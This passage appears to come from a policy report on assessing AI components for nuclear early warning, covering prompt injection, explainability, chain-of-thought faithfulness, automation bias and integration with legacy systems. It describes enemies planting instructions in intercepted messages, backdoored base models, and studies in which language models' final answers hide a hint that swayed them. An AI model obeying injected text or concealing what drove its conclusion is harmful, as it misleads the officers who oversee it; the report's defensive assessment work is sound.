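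Text inputs are also more dangerous than numerical ones such as satellite readings, because a report can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. An enemy who knows that a model will read his public statements or intercepted messages can insert an instruction to play down everything else. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and lists it as a separate kind of attack on generative AI. The attacker needs no access to the model, its training data or the network it runs on. Authentication does not help either, since the enemy really did write the message.

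Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. Testers can instead give the model the same report twice, the second time with an irrelevant paragraph added, and see whether its assessment changes. They should also hide instructions in some reports and count how often the model follows them. Both tests can reveal that a model is easily manipulated, but they will almost certainly miss a trigger phrase known only to the attacker.

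Errors are also harder to count in a program that reads reports. The classifier is either right or wrong about a launch, but two good analysts may disagree about whether a summary of ten diplomatic cables is fair, and the worst error may be something the model left out. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists clear evaluation criteria and time for human review as features of a lower-risk application. The classifier has clear criteria but leaves very little time for review. A program that reads reports often lacks such criteria but allows more time, since tension between states usually builds over days.

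The owner should use that time. The model can attach the original sentences to every claim in its summary so that an analyst can check the claim, and analysts should regularly read a random selection of complete reports to see what the summaries omitted. The model should not be able to send messages or change records. Agreement between two models should not count as independent confirmation if both are built on the same company's base model, because a backdoor in that model could affect both. Nobody should enter the summary into a warning assessment as though it were data from another sensor, since some of the text behind it came from the enemy.

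## Judging whether a system's output can be explained

Suppose the example classifier's network is secure, its link works, its readings are genuine and its training data look clean. It gives a detection a score of 0.97, and the watch officer wants to know why. If the alarm is false and nobody can explain it, the result could be the catastrophe that Dumbacher and Stoutland feared. They also thought machine learning could make warning data more reliable in general, so their concern is with the rare error and how people respond to it.

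In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) imagines an advanced computer reporting an American missile attack to Russia's leaders, with a high-resolution map of the missiles. The leaders might trust the report without knowing how the computer had reached it, whereas they could ask a human analyst how he knew and challenge his logic and data. Tegmark, a physicist, describes following his car's navigation system down a forest road that ended in a snowbank, but he offers little other evidence that leaders would be so trusting.

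### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

The classifier's developers have months and can still retrain it, so they want to know what it has learned in general, such as whether it recognizes rockets by their rising brightness or by the locations of test ranges. A certifier has weeks and needs evidence that the developers' claims hold across many detections. The watch officer has about three minutes to judge one detection, or about 15 seconds for each if twelve alerts arrive together.

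Investigators also need an explanation after a false alert. They have days or months to find one, but they can work only with what the system saved. NORAD's investigators could never reproduce the failure of November 1979. For every alert, the classifier should therefore store the readings, the software version and any explanation shown on the officer's screen.

A standard that requires the classifier to be "explainable" should also specify who will use the explanation, what question it must help them answer, and how long they have to answer it. For example, it might set a requirement that an assessor can test in a day: within 20 seconds of an alert, nine out of ten officers can identify the reading that raised the score most and find it in the raw data.

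### Five kinds of explanation

| Method | What it might show for the alert | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The rule that produced the score | Everyone |
| Scores for each input | Brightness added 0.61, movement added 0.26 | Designers, certifiers and trained officers |
| Similar past cases | The five closest detections and their labels | Everyone, but officers above all |
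| Study of the network's internal representations | Parts of the network that respond to movement | Designers and some certifiers |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph giving reasons | Everyone can read it, but few can check it |

A readable model might score each detection on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the brightness rose for at least 30 seconds and whether the source moved. A certifier can check the scores for all 32 possible sets of answers in an afternoon. The explanation of a score is always accurate because it is the program itself. With 20 questions, there are more than a million sets of answers, and the model is no longer readable in any useful sense.

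Developers often object that a readable model is less accurate. The assessor should ask them to build one and measure the difference. If the readable model detects 396 of the 400 real launches and the neural network detects 398, the gap is too small to show that the network is more accurate.

Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They connect this preference with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A neural network can also do that once its training is finished, but nobody can read its logic, so a developer who shows that the network is predictable has not shown that anyone can explain its output.

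For a network, a common approach is to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. A program removes an input, runs the classifier again and records the change. Suppose the score is 0.97 with both the brightness and movement readings, 0.95 with brightness alone, 0.60 with movement alone and 0.10 with neither. Removing movement lowers the score by only 0.02, so movement looks unimportant. But adding movement to an empty record raises the score by 0.50. A formula from game theory, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

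- Brightness: (0.85 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.61
- Movement: (0.50 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.26

Together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.97. Movement contributed either 0.02 or 0.26, depending on the method, and both figures are correct under the definitions used. The figures also depend on what replaces a missing reading, since substituting the average reading of a forest fire gives different results from substituting zero. The officer also cannot tell from a contribution of 0.26 whether the source moved or the satellite's camera wobbled.

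Past cases may be easier to use in a hurry. The program searches the training data for the detections most similar to the new one and displays them with their labels, for example four test launches and a gas flare. The officer can compare the brightness curves herself, and a mislabeled case might expose poisoned data. But the search always returns a closest case, even if it isn't very similar, so the display has to show how close the match is. In a nuclear attack, even the closest match would be a launch of another kind. A case that looks similar on the screen may also have had little effect on the network's score.

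Researchers can also record the activity of the network's internal units for thousands of detections, then train a small program, called a probe, to predict whether the source was moving from that activity alone. If the probe succeeds, the network holds information about movement. It may not use that information, so the researchers alter the activity that represents movement and see whether the score changes. The same method could show a designer that the network relies on the locations of test ranges. The work is slow, usually explains only part of what a network does, and gives the watch officer nothing she can use during an alert.

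A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which suits components that read reports. The example classifier produces only numbers. If its developers attach a language model to it, that model will use the score and the readings to write a likely reason for the score. This explanation may be wrong even when the score is right, because the language model did not produce the score.

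### Checking that an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Assessors have to test the two separately, because a well-written false explanation is plausible, and a correct list of 300 numerical contributions to the output will convince hardly anyone.

To test input scores, the assessor can remove the three readings the method ranks highest. If the classifier's score falls from 0.97 to 0.30, while removing three random readings lowers it only to 0.90, the ranking contains real information. The assessor can also scramble the network's internal numbers until it can no longer recognize launches. If the explanation looks the same afterwards, it did not depend on what the network learned.

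Testers can learn more by planting a known cause. They train a copy of the classifier on data in which the time stamp of every launch ends in 7. They change that digit in some new detections to confirm that the copy relies on it, then check whether the explanations mention the time stamp. If the explanations describe rising brightness instead, the explanation method has failed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because real shortcuts are likely to be subtler.

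Researchers test language models in much the same way, by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer to a multiple-choice question is right. The researchers pick that answer at random from those the model did not choose when asked without the hint. They then examine only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer, since in those cases the hint is the likely cause of the switch.

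A hint can change a model's answer even if the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers several explanations, including a subtle bias that builds up as the model writes but mostly goes unstated. To distinguish between them, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and measure how the final answers change. An assessor could use this method on a program that reads diplomatic reports. If the share of runs that end in "attack likely" rises from 20 to 70 percent over ten sentences, and none of those sentences gives a reason for the rise, the written reasoning probably leaves out something that influenced the conclusion.

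Some models write out long reasoning before the answer that users normally read, and *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the two. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8 and 3 percent for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8 and 5.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An officer who read only the answers would almost never learn about the hint. These were extreme cases, and faithfulness varied widely between model families, so an assessor has to test the specific model on offer. The buyer should also insist on access to the full reasoning so that certifiers can read samples of it, which an officer will not have time to do.

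Every model family tested was less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters in a headquarters, where a report may well include a sentence like "the general believes an attack is coming".

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends the opposing view, that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that a mention proves little, because a model may mention the hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence. The experiments used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not settle the question for larger ones. The distinction between a false explanation and an incomplete one is still sound, but an incomplete explanation can be just as dangerous for a warning officer. If it lists three good reasons for an alert and leaves out a faulty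 clock, she will check the three reasons and find nothing wrong.

Mishra and Reiner's glossary describes step-by-step reasoning as making an AI's thinking "more transparent and verifiable". The hint experiments support the weaker claim that the written reasoning gives a certifier something to test. Nobody should treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

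Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine that deserves trust, and either error can be fatal. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defense missiles contributed to two accidents and three deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made the problem worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

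Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI. It peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

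Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. But their measure counts every change of answer, including sensible changes after good advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, hardly better than guessing, which gave many of them good reason to take advice from anyone.

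Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the survey participants in 9 percent. Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

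These percentages are easy to misread because they are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When Kahn and colleagues restricted their statistical model to trials with wrong advice, they estimated error rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 45 percent also appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that people reject good advice nearly half the time.

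The gap between the groups is more convincing. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They suspect that military training helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets are also students, and identifying aircraft in a survey for course credit is very different from working a night shift in a warning center.

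The most useful finding for certifiers is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group. Officers with similar training would probably be influenced by a certificate, which makes a mistaken certificate more dangerous.

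The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alert. With the classifier, officers would make such an error if they missed a real launch because it received a low score. They could catch the launch only by looking at detections the program had not flagged, so an explanation attached to alerts would not help them.

Neither experiment gave participants an explanation of the advice, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who concluded that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output themselves. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors from misplaced trust when a machine was always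 highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers using an excellent classifier would thus get little practice in disagreeing with it.

### Fewer errors but more false alerts

Suppose watch officers in a drill judge two equally difficult sets of 1,000 alerts, each containing 50 wrong alerts. One set comes with persuasive explanations and the other has none. The figures are invented.

| Result | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
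|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts accepted, out of 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Right alerts rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 5 |
| Total errors | 49 | 45 |
| Share of wrong alerts caught | 40% | 20% |

With explanations, the officers made four fewer errors in total but accepted a third more false alerts. The explanations had made them more willing to accept any alert, and because 95 percent of the alerts in the drill were correct, this reduced total errors. A contractor could still truthfully report that explanations made the officers more accurate.

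Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. The officers rejected 14 fewer real launches and accepted 10 more false ones. If accepting a false alert does more than 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a real one, the explanations made things worse. Commanders should decide the ratio between the two harms before the drill, for the same reason they should set the other pass marks before testing.

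Whether explanations reduce errors also depends on the proportion of alerts that are false. In the hypothetical year used earlier, the classifier raised about 30 alerts, of which 10 were false. If officers behaved as they did in the drill, they would make about 6.4 errors a year without explanations (60 percent of 10, plus 2 percent of 20) and 8.1 with them. Explanations would therefore increase total errors in service, although they reduced them in the drill. At the drill's error rates, explanations increase total errors when more than about 7 percent of alerts are false.

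A better drill would compare several groups of officers. One group would see only the score, and another would also see the explanation. A third group would have to record their own judgment of the raw readings before seeing the score, which is one way to make them check for themselves. Testers would also give some officers an explanation from a different alert. If these officers accept alerts as readily as those given the correct explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation without checking its content.

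Such drills need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent in the share of wrong alerts that officers catch, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group has to judge about 80 wrong alerts. At the drill's error rate, that means 1,600 alerts per group, and more if a few officers supply all the judgments. Testers could save time by including more wrong alerts, but if Lyell and Coiera are right, frequent errors would keep the officers more suspicious than they would be after a year of correct alerts, and the drill would understate the danger.

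### Explanation against measured reliability

Some people would ban systems whose logic nobody can explain from nuclear warning and planning. Their argument starts from Tegmark's point that leaders can question a human analyst. An officer who sees only a classifier's score has little information for catching an error that testers did not foresee. A promise to keep humans in control also means less if they cannot examine the reasons for a machine's output.

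The argument is particularly strong for planning. Dumbacher and Stoutland describe a system at US Strategic Command that turns data on weapons' effects into targeting recommendations for both nuclear and conventional strikes. They quote a description of this semi-automated tool as "right in the decision-making process". In 2020, the contracts to automate its suggested courses of action had not been awarded. If a future version used a neural network to rank options, nobody could measure how often its advice was right, because there is no record of nuclear wars to compare it with. Planners would have to judge the advice by its assumptions, such as the expected damage and the enemy's likely response, which they could do only if the program showed them.

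Opponents of a ban think that measured reliability matters more than explainability. Few airline passengers could explain how an altimeter works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism. Evidence on explanations also supports the opponents, because false explanations can be persuasive, and persuasive ones can make officers catch fewer errors. If a network misses half as many launches as the readable program it would replace, a ban would reduce leaders' warning time to preserve an account of the program's logic that officers might never use.

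Some software is also valuable because it finds what people overlook. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and identify connections that human analysts might miss. A rule that allowed only outputs whose reasoning an analyst could easily follow might exclude many of the connections the technology is meant to find.

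People have reasons to trust altimeters and aspirin that they don't have for trusting the classifier. A pilot may not be able to explain how an altimeter works, but its makers know that it measures air pressure and can predict when the weather will make it wrong. Nobody could explain how aspirin worked, but doctors gave it to millions of patients and saw its effects. The classifier's designers can explain only part of what the network does, and its record contains 400 real launches, none of them from a nuclear attack.

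The shortage of realistic trials affects some claims more than others. Twenty years of data at the hypothetical rate include almost 200,000 fires and other harmless heat sources. If the classifier had flagged none of them in an independent test, the rule of three would support a false-alert rate below about one in 67,000. That would be good evidence that it can ignore ordinary fires in peacetime, however it works internally. But the test would not show how it performs during a mass attack with jamming or against an enemy who chooses the inputs, and there are almost no data for measuring performance in those conditions.

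Scarce data also weaken the case for explanations. Assessors test faithfulness on the same recordings and simulations, so a method that correctly explains scores for test launches may fail during an attack. A readable model avoids this problem because its rules stay the same for every input. The rules can still be wrong, for example if they exclude a type of missile that nobody has seen before, but an engineer can find that error by reading them.

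A ban on all unexplainable logic would therefore be too broad. It would rule out a network with a long record of filtering out forest fires well, even if officers could see everything it removed. For recognizing an attack, neither measured reliability nor a paragraph of written reasons is enough on its own. The classifier's developers could run a small readable program beside the network, using the same readings, and display both results. When the two agree, the officer has a rule she can check. When they disagree, she knows that the network's score depends on something the rules do not cover, and she can look at the raw readings and call another sensor's operators before deciding whether to report a launch. This does not protect against false readings that reach both programs, and officers will learn to ignore the readable program if it is much less accurate than the network.

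## Fitting a new component into the existing nuclear enterprise

A readable program running beside the example classifier helps officers only if both programs get the same readings, in the same units, for the same moment. If one runs two seconds behind the other, they will disagree about fast-moving sources, and the officers will waste time looking for something in the sky to explain the difference. Dumbacher and Stoutland cover such faults in their fifth risk, "system engineering or programmatic problems" that come from integrating new tools into the existing enterprise. Engineering problems arise when parts that work separately fail once combined, and programmatic problems arise when purchases, contracts and delivery dates aren't coordinated.

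Machines can be mismatched even when none is defective and each has passed its own tests. Suppose data pass through 20 connections between machines, and each connection has an independent 1 percent chance of hiding a mismatch. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### When old and new equipment meet

The B61-12 bomb has to work with two generations of aircraft. Some have an analog connection to the bomb, so its new tail stays fixed and the bomb falls unguided. Others have a digital connection, the first in the B61 family, which lets the tail steer. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the tail kit had no reliability failures in tests from 2016 on. But the bomb is more accurate when dropped from an aircraft with the digital connection, so planning software has to account for which aircraft will carry it.

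By one estimate, more than 150 existing NC3 systems need either significant modernization or integration with new equipment. Owners will replace these over many years, and the number of possible combinations of old and new grows quickly. If the classifier's data pass through six machines, each of which may be old or new, there are 64 possible arrangements, and a developer who tests only the all-old and all-new versions has covered two of them. If the owner replaces the machines one at a time in a fixed order, only seven arrangements occur, and testers can try them all.

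Many mismatches come from assumptions that were too obvious to write down. An old ground station could cause these problems for the classifier:

| What the old station does | What the classifier assumes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stamps readings with GPS time | Civil time (UTC), which is 18 seconds behind | Officers compare a launch with radar data from the wrong moment |
| Sends a zero when a reading is missing | Zero means darkness | A steady fire seems to flare up after each gap |
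| Rounds positions to a tenth of a degree, about 11 km | Positions are accurate to 1 km | A rising rocket seems to stay put at first, as a fire does |
| Sends readings in batches every ten seconds | Readings arrive continuously | Some scores come ten seconds late |

At 7 km a second, a missile covers 126 km in 18 seconds. Yet the classifier would pass its tests, because its developers would use data in the format they expected. Two incidents described earlier had similar causes. The 50 missiles at Warren lost contact after a control center transmitted in the wrong time slot, and in 1980 NORAD's line tests used the same format as real warnings.

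A machine-learning classifier trained only on data from the old station may have learned to work with that station's rounded positions. A new station that sends exact positions would help every other user but might make the classifier perform worse. The classifier's developers therefore need to hear about changes to equipment they do not own.

### Reused software

Developers reuse software because it is cheaper and because years of service have exposed many of its faults. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that managers of the next-generation missile-warning satellites, Next-Gen OPIR, told auditors they would generally reuse software from the existing satellites and their ground system.

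A good service record shows only that software works in the conditions where it has been used. Suppose an old program uses a 16-bit number to count the readings a satellite sends each minute. The count can go no higher than 65,535 before starting again at zero. The old satellite never sent more than 20,000 readings a minute, so the limit never mattered. If a new satellite with a wider view sends 80,000, the program reports 14,464. A reviewer who looked only for changes to the code would miss this error, because the code is the same.

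Next-Gen OPIR reuses software from a working satellite, but its software has still needed a lot of work. GAO found in 2026 that testing of the first payload's flight software had revealed many anomalies, and that the subcontractor had put its staff on a 24-hour, seven-day schedule to avoid further delay. The subcontractor also reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering challenges. GAO does not say how many of the anomalies were in reused code, so the case is not evidence that reuse caused them.

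### The five-dollar capacitor

A capacitor, a small electrical component that stores charge, delayed the B61-12. Verdon (2019), in *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs*, testified for NNSA that the part had worked in every test, including flight tests of the complete weapon. Engineers then subjected samples to heat, mechanical stress and higher voltages than the weapon would use, to judge whether they would last 20 to 30 years. Some failed to meet the reliability requirement, although early tests about three years before had shown no problem.

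Verdon told the hearing that the original capacitors cost about $5 each and the replacements about $75 (House Armed Services Committee, 2020). He estimated that the delay would cost $600 million to $700 million for the B61-12 and $120 million to $150 million for an upgrade of the W88, a submarine missile warhead that used the same parts. NNSA could not have ordered the better capacitors at the start because the stricter standard to which they were built did not yet exist.

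The high cost came from the work needed to replace the part. In *Faulty $5 part causing nearly $1 billion nuclear arms overrun*, an Energy Department official told Roll Call that replacing it was "not like changing a spark plug", since a problem with one small part can force changes elsewhere in a weapon. Earlier delays had also used up the spare time in the W88 program's schedule. NNSA hoped to pay for part of the repair by simplifying the designs of two other warheads, so the faulty capacitor affected those programs too.

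Verdon named variation between production lots as the major cause. Two batches sold by a vendor under the same part number can age differently, and NNSA had underestimated this variation. About 30 percent of such components came from outside suppliers during the Cold War, compared with about 70 percent by 2019.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice of samples matters. Suppose a plant buys ten lots of capacitors, and 5 percent of the capacitors in one lot are weak. If engineers stress 600 capacitors from a single lot, they have only a one in ten chance of choosing the weak lot. If they stress 60 from each lot, they test the same total number but have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one weak capacitor.

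The capacitor problem belongs to the programmatic half of the fifth risk, because a commercial supply chain did not suit a product that has to sit in storage for decades and then work once. It is a poor example of an interface fault, since the capacitor worked when connected. No one knows how many of the original capacitors would have failed in service, because the stress tests went beyond normal use. NNSA's caution cost a lot of money, but it let the agency find the problem before production began. Both programs had reached first production by the time NNSA presented its budget to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2022, and Williams (2026) testified that the last upgraded W88 was finished in December 2025.

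The same cheap part went into a bomb for aircraft and a warhead for submarines. This is the most worrying detail for an assessor, because planners keep several kinds of nuclear forces partly so that a fault in one leaves the others working.

### Satellites that arrive before their ground system

A warning satellite is useless without a ground system that can control it and process its readings. In 2020, Dumbacher and Stoutland repeated GAO's warning that FORGE, the ground system for Next-Gen OPIR, might not be ready when the first satellite was. FORGE was a separate effort with its own schedule.

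| Date | Satellites | Ground system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Launches planned by 2025 | GAO warns that it may be late |
| 2023 | | GAO finds key pieces at risk of slipping beyond 2025 |
| August 2024 | First payload delivered, 13 months late | |
| May 2025 | | Command and control expected in 2028 |
| September 2025 | | Squadron accepts the data-processing part |
| January 2026 | First satellite complete, four months late | |
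| July 2026 | Launch no earlier than October 2026 | |

The 2023 warning comes from DefenseScoop (2025) and the payload delay from MeriTalk. The estimate of 2028 appears in Breaking Defense's *Space Force forging ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

GAO's warning proved partly right. According to Space Operations Command, the Space Force's 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted FORGE's data processing on September 23, 2025, before the first satellite was finished. The part of FORGE that will send commands to the satellites is running late. To cover the gap, the Space Force is preparing an interim ground system, which will later become part of FORGE. This is a sensible precaution, but the satellites will now have to be integrated twice, first with the interim system and then with its successor.

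The satellite's own delays have narrowed the gap. In 2025, GAO expected a launch no earlier than March 2026 because other missions were already waiting for rockets, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). A year later, GAO gave a launch date of October 2026 and noted that the schedule had no slack left. That October, the Space Force moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX, as SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported. Vulcan had suffered a booster failure in February. One of the payloads, a next-generation missile-warning satellite, will now fly on a Falcon Heavy rocket, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026). The swap may save time, but engineers have to check again that the satellite fits the rocket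 and can withstand its vibration.

Two programs are much less likely to both finish on time than either one is alone. If each has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and their delays are unrelated, both will be ready on the planned date only 36 percent of the time. An interim system improves those odds in a way that a shared deadline doesn't, because the satellite no longer has to wait for the final system.

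The GPS ground system is a harsher example. In April 2026 the Space Force announced that it would cancel OCX, a new ground system for GPS satellites. OCX was about ten years late, and its cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion. The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* (2026) reports that the service is upgrading the old ground system instead. That system still cannot monitor L5, a newer civilian signal that 21 GPS satellites are equipped to broadcast. The Space Force could go back to the old system partly because Lockheed Martin had first received a contract to upgrade it in 2016, when OCX fell behind schedule.

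### How an attack on conventional forces could look nuclear

Some integration problems appear only in a war. When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which is called entanglement, an enemy has an ordinary military reason to attack something the nuclear forces depend on.

Nearly half the programs in Dumbacher and Stoutland's sample serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Bombers such as the B-52 and the new B-21 can carry either kind of weapon. The new warning satellites are also shared, though less visibly. GAO describes them as warning of missile attacks on deployed forces and allies as well as on the United States. The Pentagon is also planning Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network to move information between all its forces at machine speed. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and JADC2 "are intertwined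 because, well, NC3 will operate in elements of JADC2."

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one wants to destroy the other's air base with conventional missiles. The defender's infrared satellites would detect the launch and give the base a few minutes to shelter its crews and ready its interceptors, so the attacker jams the satellites and disables their ground station an hour beforehand. The defender also uses these satellites to detect nuclear missiles, and its officials learn that they can no longer see launches from the enemy's silos. A nuclear first strike might begin the same way, so they send bombers into the air as a precaution. The attacker sees the bombers and has to decide whether they are about to strike.

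The blinded satellites also can no longer help identify a false alarm. In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack after a radar alarm was 9 percent if the satellites were working and detected nothing. Without satellite data, the chance was 91 percent.

Whether leaders should treat the blinding of the satellites as a sign of a coming nuclear strike depends on how many other reasons the enemy had for it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the enemy is planning a nuclear strike, and a 90% chance that an enemy planning one would blind the satellites. An enemy fighting only a conventional war would have a 30% chance of blinding them if they help conventional forces, but a 0.3% chance if they don't.

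| | Shared satellites | Nuclear-only satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the enemy blinds them | 30% | 0.4% |
| Chance that a blinding is preparation for a nuclear strike | 0.3% | 23% |

Sharing satellites makes attacks on them far more common and much weaker evidence of nuclear plans. Leaders who understood this would stay fairly calm. But leaders might instead react to the loss of shared satellites as though the probability of such plans were 23 percent, and they would have about a hundred times as many occasions to make that mistake. People's behavior in such a position can't be calculated, but war games give some indication of it.

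### The case for sharing

Dumbacher and Stoutland point out that states sometimes mix the two missions on purpose. An enemy who knows that attacking a satellite might start a nuclear war may decide to leave it alone. If so, the 30 percent in the example is too high. But even if fear of escalation cut it to 3 percent, the enemy would blind shared satellites for conventional reasons about ten times as often as nuclear-only ones. This deterrent also works only if the attacker knows what the target does. A large warning satellite is hard to mistake for something else, but a hacker who disables a server in a joint network may not know that nuclear messages pass through it.

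Resilience is a better argument for sharing than deterrence. Sharing lets a state afford more equipment, and Dumbacher and Stoutland note that combining military and commercial payloads on satellites could make it hard for even a dedicated attack to destroy American early warning. The Space Force is moving in this direction by putting large numbers of satellites in low orbits. By July 2026 it had 63 of one new generation in orbit, part of a network meant for both tactical communications and missile warning. If an enemy disables one of 60 satellites, the others still work, so officials have less reason to panic. Having many satellites therefore reduces the danger of entanglement, while the deterrence argument depends on each attack seeming frightening.

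This resilience may not extend to the ground system. Space Operations Command says FORGE will support the existing satellites as well as the new ones in high, medium and low orbits. If all their readings go through the same software, a fault or an intruder there could cut off the readings from every satellite at once.

Complete separation would be expensive, and Dumbacher and Stoutland think some entanglement may be inevitable. For the classifier, a reasonable rule is that any shared connection should bring the nuclear mission an identifiable benefit. That rule would allow the classifier to use one more satellite's readings, but not to send its alerts into a joint network just because the network can accept them.

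### End-to-end trials with the old equipment

Before anyone relies on a new component, testers should run it alongside the old one on live data, from the satellite's signal to the officer's screen. SpaceWar reported that FORGE's developers did something similar during a trial period, testing an early part of the system extensively against real events alongside the older systems.

The testers could connect the classifier to the old ground station for six months while officers continue to rely on the existing program. At the hypothetical rate, the classifier would process 5,000 detections in that time, including ten launches. If the two programs disagree about 1 percent of the detections, analysts will have 50 cases to explain, few enough to examine one by one. Mismatched clocks and formats should show up within days because they affect nearly every reading.

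The trial's ten launches are too few to measure rare errors. Even if the connected system caught all ten, testers could claim only that it misses fewer than about one in four. They should therefore also replay recordings of the 400 known launches, feeding them in at the ground station's receiver so that they pass through every machine and format conversion. They should repeat this test for each mixture of old and new equipment that the replacement plan will create, and with as many simultaneous launches as a large attack might involve.

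Engineers can't easily test a whole satellite and its connections under orbital conditions before launch, so they rely on simulation. The managers of the Next-Gen OPIR satellites for high orbits dropped plans for a digital twin, a complete virtual copy, around 2021 because of cost and schedule. They instead use several separate simulations and a test with a processor like the one that will fly. The polar satellite team built parts of a shared digital model but gave up after having trouble connecting them. End-to-end trials as good as those on the ground won't be possible until the satellites are in space.

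End-to-end trials would not have caught the problem with the capacitor either, because it passed all of them. Parts that have to last for decades also need stress tests.

### A map of what the parts share

The map of connections drawn for the intrusion tests shows how data enter and leave the classifier. The assessor should add everything the classifier shares with other systems, such as clocks, power supplies, software libraries, parts from the same production lot, and the few engineers who understand the old ground station. A shared item matters most when it links two things that someone has counted as independent, like the bomb and the warhead that use the same capacitor.

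The map should also show which conventional forces use each item. If the classifier's ground station sends readings to a regional missile-defense unit, an enemy in a conventional war has a reason to attack the station. If the feed stops, officers can then report both that the sensor is blind and that the station serves a unit in the war zone. They still shouldn't guess at the enemy's intentions, but leaders will know that the conventional war could explain the loss.

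The assessor can try to draw such a map from documents, but owners often don't know who uses their data. A simple check is to announce a short planned outage and see who complains.

### Rehearsing the return to the old system

Every plan for a new component should include a way for users to return to the old system. The Space Force took months to return to its old GPS ground system, but a watch center that lost the classifier during a warning would have only minutes. The old program must therefore already be running, with its results available at a single keystroke.

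Officers should practice switching back to the old program in unannounced drills, and testers should time the switch and check that no detections are lost. Officers should also practice returning to the classifier, since it may come back with a backlog or an outdated threshold. Military units lose skills quickly as people leave. If a third of the officers leave each year and newcomers learn only the classifier, after three years about 30 percent will have used the old program for real work. Working one shift a month on the old program would keep everyone in practice.

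The old program also has to keep working when the classifier fails. If the classifier reads the satellite's messages with code reused from the old program, a message that stops the classifier may also stop the old program. The map should show this shared code, and the rehearsal should include at least one fault in it.

Keeping two systems costs money and gives intruders more software to attack, so the owner will want to retire the old one. But if both ran for a year and the new classifier detected all twenty launches in that time, the record would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about one in seven. Some changes also make it impossible to go back to the old system long before anyone switches it off, for example when a new ground station stops sending data in the old format. The replacement plan should give the date of each such change, and the owner should not make the change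 until the classifier has kept working through at least one software update, one clock failure and one change of satellite.

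## Deciding whether to accept the system, and reviewing it afterwards

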